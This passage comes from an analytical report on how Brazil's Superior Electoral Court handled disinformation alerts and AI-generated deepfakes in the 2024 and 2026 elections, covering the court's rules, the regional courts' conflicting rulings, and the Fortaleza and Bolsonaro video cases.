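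A better defence is that Brazil's electoral courts have never been purely passive, since their judges have a "police power" to stop unlawful campaign material without waiting for a lawsuit. The other main argument is speed. Borges, in *A possibilidade de remoção de conteúdos desinformativos pelas plataformas digitais*, argues that even fast electoral courts cannot keep up with social media alone, so platforms need to be able to act without a prior order. Garcia, in *A justiça eleitoral e desinformação*, also sees the speed of removal as a practical difficulty, but would keep state repression as a last resort and put more weight on education and reliable information.

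The 2024 figures make it unlikely that the court used SIADE for censorship on a large scale. It sent platforms other than WhatsApp 390 alerts in almost five months, and the platforms were free to reject them. But the objection about the court's several roles would apply even if it had reported only one post. The court could partly address this objection with little effort by telling users when it had reported them and by publishing how the platforms responded.

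The AEED's history gave critics a more concrete reason for concern. On 13 August 2024, six days after Cármen Lúcia signed the memoranda, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo began publishing leaked messages from 2022 and 2023 between aides to Alexandre de Moraes. While president of the TSE, Moraes had also led Supreme Federal Court inquiries into disinformation. Folha reported that his Supreme Court office had asked the AEED informally, often over WhatsApp, for reports on supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, and had then used the reports in those inquiries.

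Moraes's office replied that the procedures were official, regular and documented in the case files, that the Prosecutor General's office had taken part, and that the TSE had the authority to compile reports on illegal activity, including disinformation. Moraes also argued that it would have made no sense to send himself a formal request, since he headed the TSE at the time.

Folha's reporting covers a period before the centre existed and does not show that anyone misused an alert from the public. It is relevant because the same office later sorted the 2024 alerts. Moraes's reply addresses whether the AEED could lawfully produce the reports. His critics also asked whether a judge should choose the targets of an investigation, obtain the evidence from an office he controlled and then rule on it. The paperwork matters less for that question. The centre's procedure separates some of these steps,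 because prosecutors and police decide for themselves whether to pursue a referral.

### SIADE and the centre in 2026

It is unclear whether the centre still operated during the 2026 general elections. Its agreements with public partners were due to expire that March and April unless the parties extended them. Democracia Socialista's *Ataques à democracia e à votação eletrônica são retomados pela extrema direita*, a partisan text from April 2026, names the centre as part of the permanent programme, but this is weak evidence that it was still operating.

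The AEED certainly survived. The TSE's June staffing table, *Anexos I, II e III Resolução nº 23.764* (2026), lists three posts for it, and Nunes Marques (2026) credited its work in his 1 September speech, *Lançamento TSE Facilita*. The repository was also still in use, since the TSE (2026) promoted it in July as a way for the public to consult the court's rulings.

The TSE's *Portaria nº 495, de 4 de agosto de 2026* (2026) amended the order that had created the court's advisory council in 2017, and gave the council a new name and new duties. The council was to study disinformation, the misuse of AI and coordinated campaigns, and to recommend improvements. Its members came from ten fields, according to the TSE (2026), and advised the court's president. The council took over some duties that the 2024 ordinance had assigned to the centre, such as proposing ways to cooperate with private companies,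 but its listed duties do not include processing alerts.

Crítica's *Canal do TSE fortalece participação do cidadão no combate à desinformação eleitoral* (2026) reported in July that people could still use SIADE to flag falsehoods about voting machines, the count, and polling times and places, as well as AI-manipulated content that broke electoral rules. The TRE in Amazonas had its own disinformation committee and offered the system on its website.

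People used SIADE much more in 2026 than in 2024. It received 16,775 alerts between 16 August, when the official campaign began, and about 19 October, less than a week before the runoff, according to PB Agora's *Aprenda como denunciar desinformação eleitoral ao TSE* (2026). That is around 260 a day, almost four times the rate in September and October 2024. Some of the increase was to be expected because this was a presidential election. The total was well below that of 2022, although the two counts cover different periods and categories.

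## How AI-generated content and deepfakes were dealt with

Judges made most of the decisions about AI-generated material in the 2024 elections, usually because a candidate or party had sued. The centre, which could only pass on alerts, played a smaller part. The rules were new, and the regional courts disagreed about what a deepfake was. In 2026 the TSE itself gave two different answers to that question in less than four months.

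### The rules of February 2024

In February 2024 the TSE added most of its AI rules to the propaganda resolution as two articles, 9-B and 9-C.

Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI if they label the content. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology used. Audio clips need a notice at the start. Still images need a watermark and a mention in the audio description. Videos need an opening notice, a watermark and a mention in the audio description, and printed material needs a notice on every page. Campaigns do not have to label improvements to picture or sound quality, graphics such as logos, or common montages that put a candidate and a supporter in the same photograph.

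Under the same article, campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, again with a label, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks these rules, the platform must remove the content or shut off the service at once, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

Article 9-C begins with a general ban on fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised claims and could damage the election. Its first paragraph bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy. This ban covers synthetic audio and video of living, dead and fictitious people, and applies even if the person has consented or the deepfake is labelled. Still images fall outside the definition of a deepfake, but the general ban and the labelling duty can apply to them.

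The penalties are severe on paper. Article 9-C treats a breach as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, once elected, their office. It also calls for an investigation under the section of the Electoral Code that punishes people who make or sell false videos about candidates.

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, broadly approve of these rules but point out that the resolution's definition of synthetic content includes anything digital technology has "significantly modified", without explaining how much modification is significant. They also expect many voters to ignore the labels, as people ignore cookie notices.

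### What the courts did and what the centre did

Two studies counted rulings by the regional electoral courts (TREs). Leite and Azeredo searched for "artificial intelligence" in rulings from 1 March to 31 December 2024 and found 310, not counting decisions by single judges. Not all 310 discussed the new rules. In *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a study for the research institute IDP, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues searched for "deepfake" and "deep fake" in rulings made up to 19 September. They found 57 and read all but one, which was under seal.

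Neither number measures how much AI content campaigns produced. Some of the 57 rulings barely discuss deepfakes. In one case from Pernambuco, a party alleged that its opponent had used a deepfake, but the court decided the case on the wording of some hashtags. The search also ended 17 days before the first round, so 51 of the cases concerned material from before the official campaign and only two concerned material from the campaign itself.

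Caballero and colleagues found no rulings on sexual deepfakes, although the press had reported at least three cases under investigation. The targets were the mayor of Bauru, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo and a council candidate in Rio de Janeiro, all women. The researchers suggest that investigations may have been slow, or that victims may have had trouble using the electoral courts, which require evidence of who was responsible for the material. The number of rulings is therefore a poor measure of the harm deepfakes caused.

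Meta's post-election report (Meta, 2024) says that electoral judges issued more than 3,000 decisions between 1 August and 31 October ordering it to restrict content on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Over the same period, Meta acted on fewer than 100 posts and accounts in response to reports from the TSE's portal and its own public reporting channel combined. Neither figure separates AI-generated content from other content.

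The report also provides some of the figures on alerts that are missing from the TSE's own data. The centre sent Meta 174 alerts about Facebook and Instagram between June and October. Even if every item Meta acted on came from the court, the response rate was probably below the 85% of 2022, though the periods do not match exactly. The TSE also referred more than 1,000 WhatsApp accounts. The company had already banned over 70, banned over 20 more because of the referral, and found no violation in over 900.

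Meta's only figure specific to synthetic content is for advertising. Advertisers declared digitally created or altered material in more than 26,000 advertisements about elections, politics or social issues, which Meta labelled "digitally created". That is about 1.5% of the 1.7 million advertisements on these subjects that Meta accepted. The real share could be higher, because Meta relied on advertisers' honesty and required a declaration only for realistic images, video and audio in certain cases. But the label also covers digital editing without AI, and the figure excludes ordinary posts.

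The quickest route to removal, an order from the TSE's president based on an earlier ruling, was of little use against deepfakes. Caballero and colleagues found that the repository's category for AI content was empty, so a deepfake could be matched to an earlier ruling only if it repeated a falsehood that the TSE had already ruled on under another heading. With no count of alerts about AI either, there is very little evidence that the centre made a difference to deepfakes in 2024.

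### A fake endorsement in Fortaleza

The TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) shows how long a complaint could take. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, posted a TikTok video in which AI had altered the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they seemed to say, roughly, "I'm with Leitão". The other party to the case was his rival André Fernandes.

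The first judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The TRE in Ceará cancelled the fine because it could not conclude that the video was capable of helping or harming anyone's candidacy. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, sitting alone at the TSE, restored the fine.

Leitão then appealed to the full court. He argued that the video was obviously humorous and crudely edited, that the Supreme Federal Court protects satire, and that the TREs treated only convincing clips as deepfakes. On 8 May 2026 the TSE unanimously rejected the appeal. It held that the ban was "objective", meaning that a candidate breaks it by falsifying content for electoral purposes, whether or not the result could mislead a voter. The court cited a 2025 decision that upheld a fine over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

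The final ruling came a year and a half after the vote, when Leitão had won the election and was in office. The fine did not threaten his position because the case concerned irregular advertising, and removing a mayor requires a separate action for abuse of power. A fine of this size, so long after the vote, is unlikely to deter a well-funded campaign.

### Satire and harmless editing

Leitão was right that several regional courts had been more lenient. Tabata Amaral, who was planning to run for mayor of São Paulo, had posted a video with the face of the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. The TRE in São Paulo ruled that this was not a deepfake, since no voter could think it was real. In Rio Grande do Sul, the TRE cleared a picture that showed two candidates as a well-known pair of clowns, calling it a crude montage that could not deceive anyone.

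In Minas Gerais, the TRE took the opposite view. A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia had published a video in which his dead grandfather, a former mayor, hugged him. The video carried a notice that it was made with AI. The court still ordered its removal, holding that the ban was total and applied even if the video had misled nobody and had no effect on the election.

Caballero and colleagues trace the courts' disagreement to the structure of Article 9-C. The general ban applies only to content that could harm the election, while the paragraph on deepfakes does not mention harm. Lenient courts read the two provisions together, so they required potential harm for deepfakes too. Stricter courts read the deepfake paragraph alone, as the TSE did in May 2026.

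The strict reading fits the text better, because the paragraph covers deepfakes that favour a candidate and deepfakes made with consent, neither of which has to deceive anyone. The strict reading also spares judges from guessing how voters will react, which is difficult. The TRE in Maranhão cleared a spoof news bulletin that reported a town's councillors missing for three years. But it ruled against another video with AI-altered audio, in which local politicians seemed to confess to being in a corrupt gang. The court said the editing might look crude to lawyers, but the video was aimed at a town of about 45,000 voters with very different levels of education.

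Still, a ban that covers a labelled AI-generated hug from a grandfather goes well beyond disinformation, so the objection about satire is strong against the rule as written. It is weaker against how the rule was applied in 2024, when several courts protected jokes, but candidates could not know in advance whether their local court would do the same.

### Proving that a clip is synthetic

Judges also disagreed about whether they needed expert evidence. In Ipojuca, Pernambuco, a judge fined two people R$20,000 for sharing videos that accused the mayor and a councillor of crimes. The pair objected that no expert had shown who made the videos. The regional electoral court (TRE) replied that sharing them was enough, and that anyone could hear that the voices were fake.

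The regional electoral court in Minas Gerais reached a different conclusion about a council candidate's video. The first judge had barred her from standing for office for eight years and fined her R$50,000. The regional court overturned the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. The appeal judge could tell that the recording had been altered, at least by cutting, but not whether AI was involved. The heavier penalties may justify the higher standard of proof, but a seven-week campaign leaves too little time for expert analysis.

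Platforms might also delete genuine recordings for fear of liability. Leite and Azeredo imagine a politician who gets an embarrassing old video removed by claiming it is an unlabelled fake. They suggest giving the person who posted it 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in serious cases such as incitement to violence.

For 2026, the TSE tried to make manipulation easier to prove. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) lets a judge shift the burden of proof if the complainant would find it excessively hard to demonstrate the manipulation. The person who posted the clip must then show how they used AI and that the information is true. Electoral courts may also make agreements with universities and other bodies that have digital forensics experts. Shifting the burden of proof helps the victim of a convincing fake, but it could be unfair to someone who forwarded a clip without knowing how it was made,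 so its effect depends largely on how often judges use it.

### Private messages

The propaganda resolution exempts messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups, with the recipients' consent. The courts therefore had to decide when a WhatsApp group stopped being private. Caballero and colleagues counted 21 cases in which judges considered whether a clip could go viral.

The regional electoral courts (TREs) reached results that are hard to reconcile in cases about content shared in groups. The Santa Catarina court accepted that a video attributing to a candidate words they had not said was untrue and damaging, but imposed no penalty because it had circulated in a private group. The Goiás court dismissed a case about a group of 108 people in a city with more than 150,000 voters. The Pernambuco court found a violation in a case where the groups had 308 members in total, and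 the Maranhão court acted over an open group of more than 700.

Under the exemption, a deepfake can reach a whole town through many small groups, none of them large enough to count as public. The TRE in Pernambuco partly solved this in the Ipojuca case by treating WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label as evidence that the videos had spread. The argument for the exemption is that a clip seen by a few friends cannot unbalance an election, and that policing it would mean policing private conversation. The 2026 resolution keeps the exemption and does not say how large a restricted group can be. This is probably the largest gap in the rules, since WhatsApp accounted for a third of all alerts in 2024.

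### New rules for 2026

Besides the changes on proof, the March 2026 resolution added several restrictions:

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank or recommend candidates or express a voting preference, even if a user asks.
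- Those systems may not create or alter sexual images of candidates, or produce campaign material that amounts to political violence against women.
- Platforms that sell political advertising must give advertisers a place to declare their use of AI.
- Once a platform knows that an electoral court has ordered the removal of a post, it must also remove identical or substantially equivalent copies without waiting for another order.

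The ban around voting day makes sense because the courts could hardly hear both sides and an appeal in three days. It does not cover a deepfake posted four days before the vote and left online, though the ordinary ban does. The rule on sexual images addresses a harm that the 2024 rulings did not, but it binds companies, and a person can make such images with software on their own computer.

A companion resolution by the TSE (2026) classes unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, also as abuse of political and economic power.

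### The AI version of Jair Bolsonaro

The deepfake ban was soon tested in a much more prominent case. On 25 July 2026, at the convention that nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president, the Liberal Party showed a video in which an AI-generated version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, supported him. The video began with a statement that it simulated the former president's image and voice.

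Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest at the time. According to Correio Braziliense's *Vídeo de IA* (2026), Supreme Federal Court judge Alexandre de Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised the video, because doing so could have breached the terms of his detention. The deepfake ban applied whether or not he had consented. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that Moraes and the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, disagreed about the case. In mid-August the TSE's judges planned to meet to seek a common position on AI, according to Imirante's *TSE se reúne nesta quinta em busca de consenso sobre IA* (2026).

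The Workers' Party asked the court to punish Flávio Bolsonaro over a video (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). On 1 September, the judges voted four to three against a fine (TVT News, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro*). The majority did not find a deepfake. Under their new criteria, a deepfake must have a degree of realism and verisimilitude (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake*).

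This is hard to reconcile with the Fortaleza judgment. In May the court had unanimously rejected the argument that crude, obviously humorous editing fell outside the ban. The March resolution had left Article 9-C unchanged, so the rulings differ because the judges read it differently. Separating realism from deception might reconcile them, since a lifelike video with a clear notice may fool nobody. But that would help the Workers' Party more than the Liberal Party, because a lifelike video of a former president would then still be a deepfake.

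The realism test answers the objection about satire and would protect the *Barbie* video, but it brings back the problem of proof. Convincing fakes, which remain banned, are the hardest to prove, and the crude ones that are easiest to identify without an expert are now the least likely to count as deepfakes. The court adopted this test about five weeks before the first round, by a single vote.
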